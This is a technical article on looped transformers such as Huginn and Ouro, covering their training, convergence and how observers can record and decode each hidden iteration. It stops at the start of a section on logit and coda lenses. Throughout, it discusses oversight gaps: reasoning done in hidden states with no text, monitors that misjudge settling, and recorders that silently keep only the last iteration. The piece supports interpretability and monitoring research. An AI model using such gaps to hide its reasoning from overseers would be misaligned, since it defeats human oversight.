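# Interpreting and monitoring the iterations of looped transformers

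## What is a looped transformer, and what does it leave for an observer to read?

A looped transformer is a language model that runs the same layers several times before it produces each token. Most current language models are ordinary transformers, which run each layer once per token. Looping gives a small model the depth of a much larger one without adding weights. But more of the model's work then happens without producing text, so anyone overseeing the model needs to know what happens during the repeated passes.

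### Layers, hidden states and written reasoning

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors go through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which mixes in information from earlier positions, and a small neural network, which transforms the vector at each position separately. The vector at a position between two layers is called the hidden state. After the last layer, the model normalises the hidden state and multiplies it by an output matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, and the model converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

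Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a chain of thought that people can read. This text is also part of the computation. In an ordinary transformer, layer 10 takes its input from what layer 9 produced at the same position and earlier ones. A result from the top layer can return to the bottom layer only if the model emits a token and takes it in again. A calculation that needs more sequential steps than the layers can perform must therefore pass through text at some point. Hidden serial depth is the number of computations that must run one after another between two emitted tokens, and in an ordinary transformer the number of layers fixes it.

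A looped transformer also feeds the output of a block of layers directly back into the same block, as a vector, without producing a token. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) contrasts chain of thought, which fills more of the model's context the longer it runs, with recurrence over layers, which adds nothing to the context. This saves context but makes oversight harder, because the added context was the part that people could read.

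### From the Universal Transformer to Ouro

*Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) brought recurrence over depth to the transformer. At each step, every position exchanges information through attention and then goes through a transition function. The weights are the same at every step, and a signal added to the vectors marks which step is running. The model also learns how many steps to run for each position, using a halting mechanism that Graves devised in 2016. On bAbI, a set of questions about short stories, the model averaged 2.3 steps when the answer needed one supporting fact, 3.1 when it needed two and 3.8 when it needed three. The step count alone therefore carried some information about the task, but an observer could infer little from a single count because the spread was wide (±2.2 on the three-fact questions).

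Theoretical results came next, and *Looped World Models* (2026) recounts the main ones. Giannou and colleagues proved in 2023 that looped transformers can simulate arbitrary programs, and Saunshi and colleagues argued in 2025 that the loops implicitly generate "latent thoughts". *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) describes a related approach, the Deep Equilibrium Models of 2019, which solve directly for the state that one more pass would leave unchanged.

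Looped language models of useful size arrived in 2025. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) ends its short history with two of them, Huginn and Ouro. Most of what is known about reading the iterations comes from these two models. Many papers have followed, and the reference list of *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (2026) has at least a dozen entries from 2026.

Designs differ in which layers repeat. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) distinguishes full-stack looping, where the output of the last layer goes back to the first, from middle-stack looping, where only a group of middle layers repeats and the rest run once. Ouro uses full-stack looping, and Huginn uses middle-stack looping.

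### Huginn: a small block between two fixed ends

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained Huginn-3.5B on 800 billion tokens. It has eight physical layers in three groups. Two layers form the prelude $P$, which encodes the prompt. Four layers form the shared block $R$, which repeats. Two more form the coda $C$, which turns the final state into token probabilities and includes the output matrix. For a prompt $\mathbf{x}$ and $r$ iterations, the prelude runs first:

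$$\mathbf{e} = P(\mathbf{x})$$

The state that the block works on starts as a random draw:

$$\mathbf{s}_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(\mathbf{0}, \sigma^2 I)$$

Each iteration $i$, from the first to the $r$-th, then updates it:

$$\mathbf{s}_i = R(\mathbf{e}, \mathbf{s}_{i-1})$$

and the coda turns the last state into probabilities:

$$\mathbf{p} = C(\mathbf{s}_r)$$

(The Huginn paper has $R$ in the last line where $C$ belongs. McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, print it correctly.)

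This design is unusual because the initial state $\mathbf{s}_0$ is random noise, independent of the prompt, and because the encoded prompt $\mathbf{e}$ enters again at every iteration, which is called input injection. At each iteration, the model concatenates the current state and $\mathbf{e}$, which each have 5,280 numbers at every position, and a matrix called the adapter maps the resulting 10,560 numbers back to 5,280 before the four layers run.

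Geiping and colleagues explain the design by comparing it with gradient descent, which finds a minimum by taking repeated small steps downhill. Each step needs the data as well as the current guess. If the procedure used the data only at the start, its result would depend on where it began. The looped block receives the prompt at every pass and starts from a random state, so training favours a block that reaches the same steady state from any start.

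The training objective bears directly on what an observer can expect to read. For each small batch of training text, Geiping and colleagues drew the number of iterations at random:

$$\tau \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(\log \bar{r} - \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2,\ \sigma\right), \qquad r \sim \text{Poisson}(e^{\tau}) + 1$$

with $\bar{r} = 32$ and $\sigma = \tfrac{1}{2}$ (this $\sigma$ has nothing to do with the noise in $\mathbf{s}_0$). Most draws fall below 32 and a few land far above it. The model runs $r$ iterations, the coda produces a prediction, and the loss scores that prediction only. To save memory, the gradient flows back through the last eight iterations at most.

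So no term in Huginn's loss requires the state after iteration 5 of a 30-iteration run to be decodable into words. But because $r$ varies, an iteration that is intermediate in one run can be the last in another, and the coda then has to decode its state. Counts around 25 or 30 are common, while counts of four or fewer occur, by the formula above, in fewer than one batch in a hundred. The middle and late iterations therefore get some indirect training in producing states the coda can decode, but the first few get almost none.

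### Ouro: the whole stack, four times

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, took the simpler route. Write $E$ for the step that turns tokens into vectors, $S$ for one pass through the whole stack of layers, $S^t$ for $t$ such passes in a row, and $O$ for the output step that gives each token a score. For a prompt $\mathbf{x}$, Ouro with $t$ loops computes

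$$O\big(S^{t}(E(\mathbf{x}))\big)$$

With $t = 1$ this is an ordinary transformer. Ouro-1.4B has 24 layers and Ouro-2.6B has 48, and both run four loops. Neither has a prelude, a coda or a random start. They also have no input injection, so the fourth loop gets information from the prompt only through the output of the third.

Zhu and colleagues began training with eight loops, but the loss spiked and the gradients oscillated, so they cut the number to four. They then initialized the larger model's 48-layer block with two copies of the smaller model's 24 layers.

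Ouro's loss touches every loop. After each pass the output matrix produces a full set of next-token probabilities, and training scores all of them, a practice known as deep supervision. A small extra component, the exit gate, looks at the hidden state $h^{(t)}$ at the end of loop $t$ and gives a probability $\lambda_t$ of stopping there. The chance that the model stops at exactly loop $t$ is then

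$$p(t) = \lambda_t \prod_{j<t} (1 - \lambda_j)$$

and the last loop takes whatever probability remains. For each predicted token the loss is

$$\sum_{t} p(t)\,\ell^{(t)} - \beta H(p)$$

where $\ell^{(t)}$ is the prediction error after loop $t$ and $H(p)$ is the entropy of the stopping probabilities, a measure of how widely they spread. Without the entropy term the gate collapses: later loops predict a little better, so they attract more weight and more training, which makes them better still, until all the weight sits on the last one. In a second stage Zhu and colleagues froze the model and trained only the gate, teaching it to continue when one more loop had actually reduced the error. At run time the model can stop as soon as the accumulated stopping probability passes a threshold chosen by the operator.

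Ouro therefore produces a usable answer after every loop, though the quality varies. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Ouro-1.4B scores 41.2% after one loop, 60.4% after two, 66.7% after three and 67.5% after four. Its score drops slightly past the trained depth, to 64.5% after eight loops.

Deep supervision does not weight the loops equally. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) measured the gate of Ouro-2.6B and found a stopping probability of 0.34 on the third loop and 0.49 on the fourth, which leaves about 0.17 for the first two together. If the gate weighted the loss in similar proportions during training, then training pushed the early loops to be readable much less strongly than the late ones.

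### Looped models made from ordinary ones

Training a looped transformer from scratch takes a lot of compute, but McLeish and colleagues showed that an existing model can be converted into one. From the 22 layers of TinyLlama, they kept the first four as a prelude, layers 11 to 18 as the shared block and the last four as a coda, and discarded layers 5 to 10. They added an adapter for input injection, as in Huginn, and continued training, raising the average number of iterations over the run. They did the same with small OLMo and Llama models, and the converted models outperformed the original models on mathematics problems for the same training compute. These retrofits are useful for interpretability because the shared block is made of layers that ran only once in a well-studied model, so researchers can compare the looped layers with the originals.

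However, training a model with the loop from the start may work better than converting it later. The technical report *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) found that it worked significantly better for a model that passes its hidden states through the same stack twice.

### Unrolling, and what a recorder can keep

To study a looped model, researchers write out the repeated passes as one long stack. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, define a virtual layer as one execution of a layer during a forward pass, so two layers repeated eight times make sixteen virtual layers. For Huginn at 16 iterations the count is

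$$2 + 4 \times 16 + 2 = 68$$

and for Ouro-2.6B it is $48 \times 4 = 192$.

| Model | Layers that run once | Shared block | Iterations | Virtual layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn-3.5B | 2 + 2 | 4 | 16 | 68 |
| Huginn-3.5B | 2 + 2 | 4 | 32 | 132 |
| Retrofitted TinyLlama | 4 + 4 | 8 | $r$ | $8 + 8r$ |
| Ouro-1.4B | none | 24 | 4 | 96 |
| Ouro-2.6B | none | 48 | 4 | 192 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | none | 22 | 2 | 44 |

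Wang and Reid number the virtual layers, counting everything from zero. On Ouro-2.6B, layer $l$ of loop $k$ is virtual layer $48k + l$, so the four loops end at virtual layers 47, 95, 143 and 191. On Huginn, layer $i$ of the shared block at iteration $k$ is virtual layer $2 + 4k + i$. For example, the third layer of the tenth iteration ($k = 9$, $i = 2$) is virtual layer 40.

Each of these addresses holds a hidden state for every token position, and someone with access to the weights can record all of them. For one token, Ouro-2.6B passes through 192 states of 2,048 numbers each, or about 393,000 numbers, and Huginn at 16 iterations passes through about 359,000. The token Huginn outputs is one choice among 65,536, or 16 bits. Because of how it was trained, Ouro also produces next-token probabilities at the end of each loop and stopping probabilities from its exit gate.

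Researchers usually record a model's states with a hook, a function attached to a layer that copies the layer's output each time the layer runs. Standard recorders store that copy under the layer's name, so in a looped model each iteration overwrites the one before. The recorder keeps only the last iteration of each looped layer and raises no error. It would keep 48 of 192 states on Ouro-2.6B, and 8 of 68 on Huginn at 16 iterations. Someone who then reported on "layer 20 of Ouro" would be describing the fourth loop without knowing it. Wang and Reid avoid this by giving each execution of a layer its own stand-in layer, whose hook copies the output only on its assigned pass.

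They document other silent failures too. Huginn draws fresh noise for $\mathbf{s}_0$ on every run, so two recordings of the same prompt differ unless one fixes the random seed. Its code also splits the iterations into a phase that tracks gradients and a phase that doesn't. If one passes the iteration count as a single number, every iteration runs without gradient tracking, and any measurement that relies on derivatives through the loop comes out as exactly zero, which a researcher could easily mistake for a finding. Wang and Reid's checks are worth copying. They test that each physical layer yields a different state at each execution and that the last virtual state reproduces the model's own output exactly.

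A monitor on a deployed model would also have to copy the states as they arise, because efficient serving discards them. Attention uses a cache of vectors, called keys and values, that the model keeps for earlier positions. Standard caches hold a separate set for every layer in every loop, so memory grows with the loop count (*LoopCoder-v2*, 2026). Zhu and colleagues reduced this memory use in Ouro by keeping only the fourth loop's cache during text generation, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, went from 78.92% to 78.85%. Operators have good reason to do the same, but the cache then holds nothing from the first three loops for any token the model has written.

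### Fewer parts, but no text in between

A looped model should be easier to understand than an ordinary model of the same depth because it has fewer distinct layers. Four layers account for 64 of Huginn's 68 virtual layers, so an analyst who worked out what those four do would have covered nearly the whole forward pass. An ordinary model of that depth has 68 different layers to work through. But the same weights can do different things to different inputs, and each iteration receives a different input from the last. How much looping reduces the analyst's work therefore depends on how much the states change between iterations.

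One worry is that Huginn can run its block dozens of times between two emitted tokens without writing anything down. Its designers see this as an advantage because they hope latent reasoning will capture "facets of human reasoning that defy verbalization". If it does, there may be no sentence that expresses the reasoning well for a monitor to recover. Decoding an intermediate state into tokens helps only partly. It can show that the model already favours "7" after the second loop, but not the arithmetic that led there.

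Sebastian Raschka, in a note on reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, thinks the worry is overblown. He argues that reusing layers adds computation in hidden states before the next token, as ordinary layers do, and does not by itself suppress a written chain of thought. He grants that a model that loops more might write fewer reasoning tokens, but says a bigger model might too. The small open models support his main point. Ouro's "Thinking" versions loop four times per token and still write out their reasoning. Huginn at 16 iterations is barely deeper than Qwen3.6-27B, the ordinary 64-layer model that Wang and Reid use as their baseline.

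The comparison with a bigger model is imperfect because raising Huginn's iteration count makes it deeper after training, and an ordinary model has no such setting. *LoopCoder-v2* gives 50 iterations as the upper end of Huginn's use, and at that count its eight physical layers unroll to 204. Ouro has much less room to go deeper, because its scores fall beyond the four loops it trained with. The number of loops within that range still makes a large difference to its answers. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking solves 71.6% of the problems in OlympiadBench, a collection of competition mathematics and science questions, with four loops per token, and 2.2% with one.

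## Does every iteration repeat the same computation?

A layer with fixed weights can behave differently from one iteration to the next. For example, a layer that computes $\max(0, x - 3)$ outputs 0 if its input is 1 at the second iteration, and 2 if its input is 5 at the tenth. Someone who studied only the second iteration would conclude that the layer does nothing.

An auditor can avoid analysing all 32 iterations separately if the states entering the block hardly change after iteration 20, because an account of iteration 20 then also covers the later ones. If the states keep changing, the auditor has to check each iteration, and a model that runs for more iterations than usual may perform computations nobody has examined.

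### Each layer has its own resting state

A fixed point is a state that the block maps to itself, so further iterations leave it where it is. The state can still change inside the block, from layer to layer, as long as it comes back at the end of the pass. Blayney and colleagues prove that once the block as a whole has reached a fixed point, every layer in it has reached one too. For a block of two layers, $B_1$ followed by $B_2$, suppose $B_2(B_1(x^*)) = x^*$ and write $y^* = B_1(x^*)$. Then

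$$B_1(B_2(y^*)) = B_1\big(B_2(B_1(x^*))\big) = B_1(x^*) = y^*$$

so the state after $B_1$ also returns to itself after a full cycle. For longer blocks, one repeats the step layer by layer.

The layers' resting states can differ. Let the state be a single number, with $B_1(x) = 0.5x + 2$ and $B_2(x) = 0.5x$, and start from 0:

| Iteration | After $B_1$ | After $B_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
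| 3 | 2.625 | 1.3125 |
| 4 | 2.656 | 1.328 |
| Limit | 8/3 | 4/3 |

A full pass computes $0.25x + 1$, so each iteration divides the distance to the limit by four. The number keeps alternating between 8/3 and 4/3, but each layer's output becomes constant. An analyst should therefore compare a layer with itself across iterations, because comparing neighbouring virtual layers would show continual change even in a model that had settled completely.

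### Three models settle and one keeps drifting

Blayney and colleagues looked for this behaviour in Huginn, Ouro-1.4B, a Llama model that McLeish and colleagues had retrofitted, and Parcae-770M, one of a family of models that Prairie and colleagues designed in 2026 to loop stably. They gave each model 256 GSM8K problems with their worked solutions and ran it for 128 iterations. For layer $l$ at iteration $r$ they measured the distance from the hidden state to its value at the last iteration:

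$$\lVert \mathbf{h}_{l,r} - \mathbf{h}_{l,128} \rVert_2$$

This distance is zero at iteration 128 for any model, so the thing to look at is how early it gets small. In Huginn, the retrofitted Llama and Parcae it fell quickly and stayed low. Ouro kept drifting and never reached a fixed point. (Ouro trained with four loops, so most of this run lies far outside anything its training covered.)

Ouro keeps drifting even though the change from each loop to the next shrinks to a low level. Shrinking steps can still add up to an unlimited distance, as the sum $1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots$ does. A monitor that checked only whether the last step was small could therefore wrongly classify Ouro as settled.

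Once the states settle, attention has to settle as well. Let $X_t$ be the input to a layer's attention step at iteration $t$, $B$ an upper limit on its size, $d$ the dimension of the attention head and $\kappa$ the norm of the product of the query and key matrices, which together determine how strongly positions attend to each other. Blayney and colleagues show that the attention pattern $\mathcal{S}$ obeys

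$$\lVert \mathcal{S}(X_t) - \mathcal{S}(X_{t-1}) \rVert \le L\,\frac{2B\kappa}{\sqrt{d}}\,\lVert X_t - X_{t-1} \rVert$$

where $L$ limits how much the softmax, the function that turns scores into attention weights, can amplify a change. The factor 2 arises because the state enters the attention scores twice, as query and as key, and a change in it acts through both. With the known value $L = \tfrac{1}{2}$, the multiplier on the right is $B\kappa/\sqrt{d}$. The weights are the same at every iteration, so $\kappa$ is too, and the attention pattern can change only if the state does. In an ordinary transformer the next layer has its own query and key matrices, and its attention can look completely different even if the state has barely moved.

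The bound guarantees that a small change in state causes only a limited change in attention, but a large change in state may also leave attention unchanged. Ouro seems to be an example. Each layer's attention patterns were similar across all eight loops, although its states had no fixed point to converge to.

Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, make the same distinction between Huginn and Ouro. They cite a test in which each token keeps only the keys and values from its last iteration, which should do little harm if those from earlier iterations were nearly the same. Accuracy on GSM8K barely changed for Huginn but collapsed for Ouro. The Ouro result is hard to reconcile with that of Zhu and colleagues, who kept only the fourth loop's cache during text generation and lost less than a tenth of a point. The two tests may have differed in where they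 discarded the earlier caches, for instance in the prompt as well as the generated text. Until the discrepancy is explained, the distance measurements are better evidence that Ouro drifts.

Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025), in *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, trained a 12-layer model of GPT-2 size with three separate loops, over layer 4, layers 5 and 6, and layer 7. Step sizes inside each loop fell sharply within five to ten iterations, while the move from one loop to the next was much larger than a typical step. The cosine between consecutive steps settled at about 0.5 to 0.65, an angle of 50 to 60 degrees, so each step still went partly in the direction of the one before. The paper slightly overstates this result when it describes the steps as increasingly orthogonal. The results come from one small model, and the measurements are averaged over tokens.

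### The stages of an ordinary model recur in each pass

The layers of an ordinary transformer do different jobs at different depths, which Lad and colleagues named stages of inference in 2025. Blayney and colleagues use a version with three stages. Layers first mix information between tokens, then build a representation useful for classifying the text, and finally refine the next-token prediction. A looped model could spread these stages across its iterations, with early ones mixing and late ones refining, or it could go through all three stages in every iteration.

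To measure mixing, Blayney and colleagues use the entropy of the attention weights, which is high when a position attends evenly to many tokens. Let $a_{ij}$ be the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, which is either itself or an earlier one. Position $i$ then scores

$$m_i = -\frac{1}{\log i}\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\log a_{ij}$$

and the mixing score is the average of $m_i$ over all positions except the first, which can attend only to itself. Dividing by $\log i$, the largest entropy possible at position $i$, puts every position on a scale from 0 to 1. If the fourth token attends equally to all four available tokens, it scores 1. If it splits its attention between two of them it scores $\log 2/\log 4 = 0.5$, and if it attends to a single one it scores 0.

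Plotted over all virtual layers, the score had the same profile in every iteration, and each layer's score soon became nearly constant across iterations. The average correlation between each iteration's profile and that of a comparable ordinary model was 0.89 for the retrofitted Llama, 0.81 for Parcae and 0.47 for Ouro, whose first iteration had the highest correlation, at 0.64. In the retrofitted models, the prelude handles the early stages, the shared block goes through the middle stages in each iteration, and the coda handles the late ones.

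Huginn had a correlation of −0.24. It repeats itself, but its cycle does not resemble any ordinary model that Blayney and colleagues compared it with. They attribute this to the normalisation that Huginn applies to the hidden state at every layer, which prevents the very large activations that produce the usual stages in other models. To check this, they switched off the part of the retrofitted Llama that produces such activations, and its stages stopped matching those of the ordinary model. An auditor can therefore apply knowledge of ordinary transformers much better to the retrofitted Llama than to Huginn.

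For the other two stages, they used ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They trained a probe at every virtual layer to pick the right answer from the hidden states, and also decoded those states with the logit lens. Within a pass, probe accuracy generally peaked in the middle layers, and logit-lens accuracy rose towards the end. In two of the models, accuracy also changed from pass to pass. Huginn's probe accuracy climbed steeply over roughly the first ten iterations and then levelled off. In Ouro's later loops, logit-lens accuracy fell in the early layers and recovered in the late ones. Ouro has no coda, so each loop ends in a state close to a next-token prediction, and the next loop first has to turn that prediction back into a state it can process further.

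The repeating unit can also be shorter than one loop. The 48-layer block of Ouro-2.6B began as two copies of a 24-layer stack, and each half still goes through its own full set of stages. Its four loops are therefore closer to eight rounds of similar processing.

Deep supervision, which trains every loop to make a prediction, can be at most part of the reason each of Ouro's loops looks like a complete model. Blayney and colleagues trained small models with exactly four loops and a loss on the final output only, and these models also developed stages that recurred in each pass.

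### What makes a loop settle

To separate the effect of the architecture from that of training, Blayney and colleagues looped 12-layer models with random weights. None of the normalisation schemes gave a stable loop without input injection. Adding it stabilised the loop for most schemes, but not for Ouro's.

They explain part of this with a simplified update rule. Let $\mathbf{x}_t$ be the state, $\mathbf{e}$ the encoded prompt and $\mathcal{R}$ everything nonlinear that the layers do:

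$$\mathbf{x}_{t+1} = A\mathbf{x}_t + B\mathbf{e} + \mathcal{R}$$

Without $\mathcal{R}$, the loop converges only when the spectral radius of $A$, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1. The distance to the fixed point eventually shrinks by this factor per iteration, which was 0.25 in the scalar example above. Without input injection, the residual connections carry the old state forward unchanged and the layers add to it, so $A$ is the identity matrix. Its spectral radius is then exactly 1, and the loop does not converge. With input injection, the adapter matrix multiplies the old state before the layers run. If its entries start as random numbers with standard deviation below $1/\sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the width of the state, the spectral radius falls below 1 in very wide models. The common Xavier initialisation satisfies this condition.

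Training could still have pushed the value above 1, but in the models that Blayney and colleagues measured it had not:

| Model | Spectral radius of $A$ | Does the linear analysis apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 0.24 | No, it normalises the state |
| Retrofitted Llama | 0.48 | Yes |
| Retrofitted TinyLlama | 0.45 | Yes |
| Retrofitted OLMo-2 | 0.52 | Yes |

At a value of 0.48, ten iterations would shrink a deviation about 1,500-fold. The value for Huginn explains little, because a model that normalises its state doesn't follow the update rule, as Blayney and colleagues themselves point out. The same applies to Ouro. Even for the retrofitted models, the analysis leaves out attention and the small neural networks, which perform most of the interesting computation.

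Whether a loop has settled also depends on the measure. In a model that normalises only the inputs to its layers (pre-norm) and has no input injection, the hidden state grows at every pass. Blayney and colleagues call the apparent convergence of its direction an illusion, because the state has become so large that each new contribution hardly turns it. *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* counts a similar case as convergence, because every layer normalises its input and so responds only to the direction. Yet the prediction loss rose from 2.92 to 4.06 over the extra passes. The direction had moved slightly but consistently towards states that did not occur in the output matrix's training. An auditor who found high similarity between iterations in such a model could correctly conclude that the layers behave alike at each pass, but miss that the answers are getting worse.

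A loop can also settle into a state that produces wrong answers. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, trained one-layer loops to add four-digit numbers in four iterations. When they normalised only the layer's inputs, the model stayed accurate for a while past the fourth iteration, but its states grew until performance collapsed. Normalising the state itself kept it bounded, but it settled where the model gave wrong answers.

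### What happens beyond the trained number of iterations

The retrofitted Llama keeps the same mixing profile no matter how many loops it runs. The mixing profiles of Ouro's layers shift, and in late loops its stages of inference no longer match those of the four loops it trained with. We would therefore learn little about a sixteen-loop run by analyzing Ouro's first four loops.

Blayney and colleagues tested whether instability causes this while keeping almost everything else fixed. They trained versions of a 140-million-parameter Parcae model, replacing the matrix $A$ with a single number $\rho$ set to values from 0.25 to 1. The number of iterations in training averaged 8 and never exceeded 16. At $\rho = 0.25$, the stages did not change between iteration 16 and iteration 128. At $\rho = 1$, the states kept growing, the stages drifted and the predictions got worse past the trained range.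 This is the strongest evidence that stability itself matters, although it comes from a very small model.

How much accuracy Ouro loses when it runs eight loops instead of four depends on the task. On MMLU, Ouro-1.4B lost only three points. On GSM8K, Yang and colleagues measured a drop from 75.2% to 58.2%. They then fine-tuned the model with random loop counts and a penalty on the spectral radius of the whole block's derivative, including its nonlinear parts. This version still dropped from 82.0% at four loops to 74.5% at eight, but ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of data scored only 60.1% at eight.

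The training procedure can also make a loop stable. Huang and colleagues trained models with exactly five iterations and then ran them for 64. Perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose by more than 25% if the gradient had flowed back through all five iterations during training, but by at most 2% if it had flowed through only the last two. Logan (2026), in *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, varied the number of loop iterations during training. A small model always trained with four iterations had a loss of 1.97 at four and 2.50 at sixteen, while one trained with random counts had a loss of about 1.88 at both. Huginn was trained with random counts and a shortened gradient, which probably helps explain why it settles even though the linear analysis doesn't cover it.

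### Tokens that settle late or not at all

Tokens differ widely in how many loops they take to settle, which averages over a whole text hide. In a somewhat larger model that trained with eight iterations on average, Logan counted a token as still changing if one more loop noticeably changed its next-token probabilities. The median token settled at about the sixth loop. A third of tokens were still changing at loop 7, a tenth at loop 8 and one in a thousand at loop 16. Whitespace settled earliest and content words latest. Logan had only one training run at this scale, but Huang and colleagues also find that tokens settle at different loops in Huginn. There, later tokens can settle before earlier ones, and a token's position in the text predicts very little about when it settles.

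The number of iterations a token needs also depends on the content. When Geiping and colleagues stopped Huginn as soon as its prediction had stabilised, questions about moral scenarios took on average 3.5 more iterations than questions about high-school mathematics. If a monitor reads every token at iteration 8, some predictions would therefore have settled long before and others would still be changing.

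The states of some tokens in Huginn never settle. Geiping and colleagues found that the state of the "3" in a question about a 3-egg omelette follows an orbit, repeatedly returning to similar positions. The state of the word "wrong" in an unsafe request drifted steadily in one direction, a pattern they call a slider, and they suggest that the model could use it to count iterations. Both patterns recurred when they restarted the model from different random states, so the initial noise does not explain them.

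To measure how common this is, Blayney and colleagues classified every token in the GSM8K test set. Their program counts a token as settled if its state is very close in direction to the final one for at least 90% of the iterations. Without a system prompt, only about 0.02% of Huginn's tokens failed to settle. With the long persona prompt that Geiping and colleagues had used for their plots, the share was 0.14%, and 2.8% of the problems contained at least one such token. A padding prompt of the same length raised the share to only 0.05%, so the wording seems to have an effect. The figures vary a lot with the program's settings, which Blayney and colleagues chose by eye, but the behaviour was rare under all the settings they tried. Even in the problem with the largest orbit, the stages of inference stayed much the same from loop to loop.

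Orbits are rare across all tokens, but this is only partly reassuring for oversight. Geiping and colleagues often saw them on words that determine the structure of the response, and how often they occur depends on the prompt, which a user could write.

### The iterations before the state settles

Evidence that iterations resemble each other can come entirely from iterations after the state has stopped changing. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, call this tail blindness. Once the state has reached a fixed point, skipping an iteration changes nothing, any measure of similarity between iterations is high, and a shared dictionary finds similar features in each iteration, whatever the model did earlier. They trained 64 small looped models on two simple tasks. Among the 50 that solved enough longer examples to test, skipping one iteration never made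 a correct answer wrong, although the models ranged from useless to perfect on longer inputs.

Zhang and colleagues therefore measured when the decoded answer at each position reaches its final value. On a task where the model must compute a running product over a sequence, the models solved the positions in order, a fixed number per iteration. They solved one position per iteration when trained with as many iterations as positions, two when trained with half as many, and four when trained with a quarter as many. So each iteration did new work until every position was solved.

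Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, found the same in a task where a model follows links from node to node around a cycle. They looped a four-layer block eight times and trained probes to detect each node on the path. On four-step questions, the nodes became readable one after another, a few layers apart, and the answer appeared by layer 16, the end of the fourth iteration. In an ordinary 32-layer model that had also learned the task, no node beyond the start was readable until layer 26, and then all of them appeared within five layers. Swapping in the state from a prompt with a different starting node confirmed that the looped model's later iterations build on these intermediate results. However, its block receives a signal indicating the current iteration, which the update rules of Huginn and Ouro lack.

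In both tasks the model repeats a rule, such as "move to the next node", and applies it to a new intermediate result each time. An auditor who worked out the rule from one iteration could apply it to the others, but would still have to read each state to know which result the model had reached. It is harder to tell whether Huginn works this way on natural text, which has no list of correct intermediate results to check against. Its probe accuracy rises over the first ten iterations or so, which suggests that the states gain most of their new information there, but Huginn's training did the least to make the first few of these iterations readable.

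## Can the model's own output head read each iteration?

The easiest way to read a hidden state is to pass it to the parts of the model that already turn states into words. This requires only the model's weights, with no training or labelled examples. In an ordinary transformer, those parts are trained to read states from the last layer and often produce nonsense when given earlier ones. The method is more promising in a looped model, because the number of iterations can vary and the output head has to work with the state from whichever iteration is last.

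### Where a readout is exact

Let $\mathbf{h}$ be the hidden state at one position, $N$ the model's final normalisation and $W$ its output matrix. The logit lens computes

$$\mathbf{z} = N(\mathbf{h})\,W$$

and the softmax turns the scores $\mathbf{z}$ into probabilities. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, also define a coda lens for Huginn, which runs the two coda layers $C$ first:

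$$\mathbf{z} = N\big(C(N(\mathbf{h}))\big)\,W$$

Here $C$ excludes the output matrix, which is written as $W$. The inner normalisation matches Huginn's code, which rescales the state before it enters the coda.

A readout of a hidden state is exact if it applies the same steps the model would use to turn that state into its output. In Ouro, the logit lens is exact at the end of every loop, because a run that stops there then applies only the normalisation and the output matrix. In Huginn, it is exact only after the last coda layer, where it reproduces the model's output.

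At the end of each Huginn iteration, the coda lens gives exactly the probabilities the model would output if it stopped there. For example, applying the lens after iteration 10 of a 32-iteration run gives the same probabilities as a 10-iteration run, provided both runs start from the same random state. The coda must also process the iteration-10 states of all earlier positions, because its attention uses them.

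This guarantee doesn't hold inside the block. Lu and colleagues call the block's four layers R1 to R4. Huginn always runs R3 and R4 before the coda, so the coda never receives the output of R2 directly. The coda lens at R2 therefore applies the coda to a kind of vector it wasn't trained on, and can't show what the model would have answered if it had stopped there.

Even an exact readout can be useless if the model has not got anywhere yet. Benchmark scores at different iteration counts give a rough idea of this, because each score is the accuracy of the answers decoded at that point. Geiping and colleagues published such scores for Huginn, and Zhu and colleagues for Ouro:

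| Model | Iterations | ARC-Easy | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn-3.5B | 1 | 34.9% | 23.6% |
| Huginn-3.5B | 4 | 57.2% | 23.3% |
| Huginn-3.5B | 8 | 66.1% | 24.9% |
| Huginn-3.5B | 16 | 68.4% | 29.2% |
| Huginn-3.5B | 32 | 69.9% | 31.4% |
| Ouro-2.6B | 1 | 72.4% | 51.6% |
| Ouro-2.6B | 2 | 85.2% | 67.6% |
| Ouro-2.6B | 3 | 87.3% | 73.6% |
| Ouro-2.6B | 4 | 87.0% | 74.6% |

The two models had different numbers of worked examples in their prompts, so scores can be compared only within each model. Up to iteration 8, Huginn does no better on MMLU than the 25% expected from guessing. The coda lens at iteration 3 shows exactly what Huginn would output at that iteration, but on questions like these the output is almost unrelated to the right answer.

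### Opposite results from the same state

Lu and colleagues tested both lenses on arithmetic with three one-digit numbers, such as (9 + 8) * 2. They ran Huginn for 16 iterations, told it to return only the final answer, and gave it four solved examples that showed no working, so any intermediate step had to happen in the hidden states. Huginn got only 19% of the 2,000 questions right.

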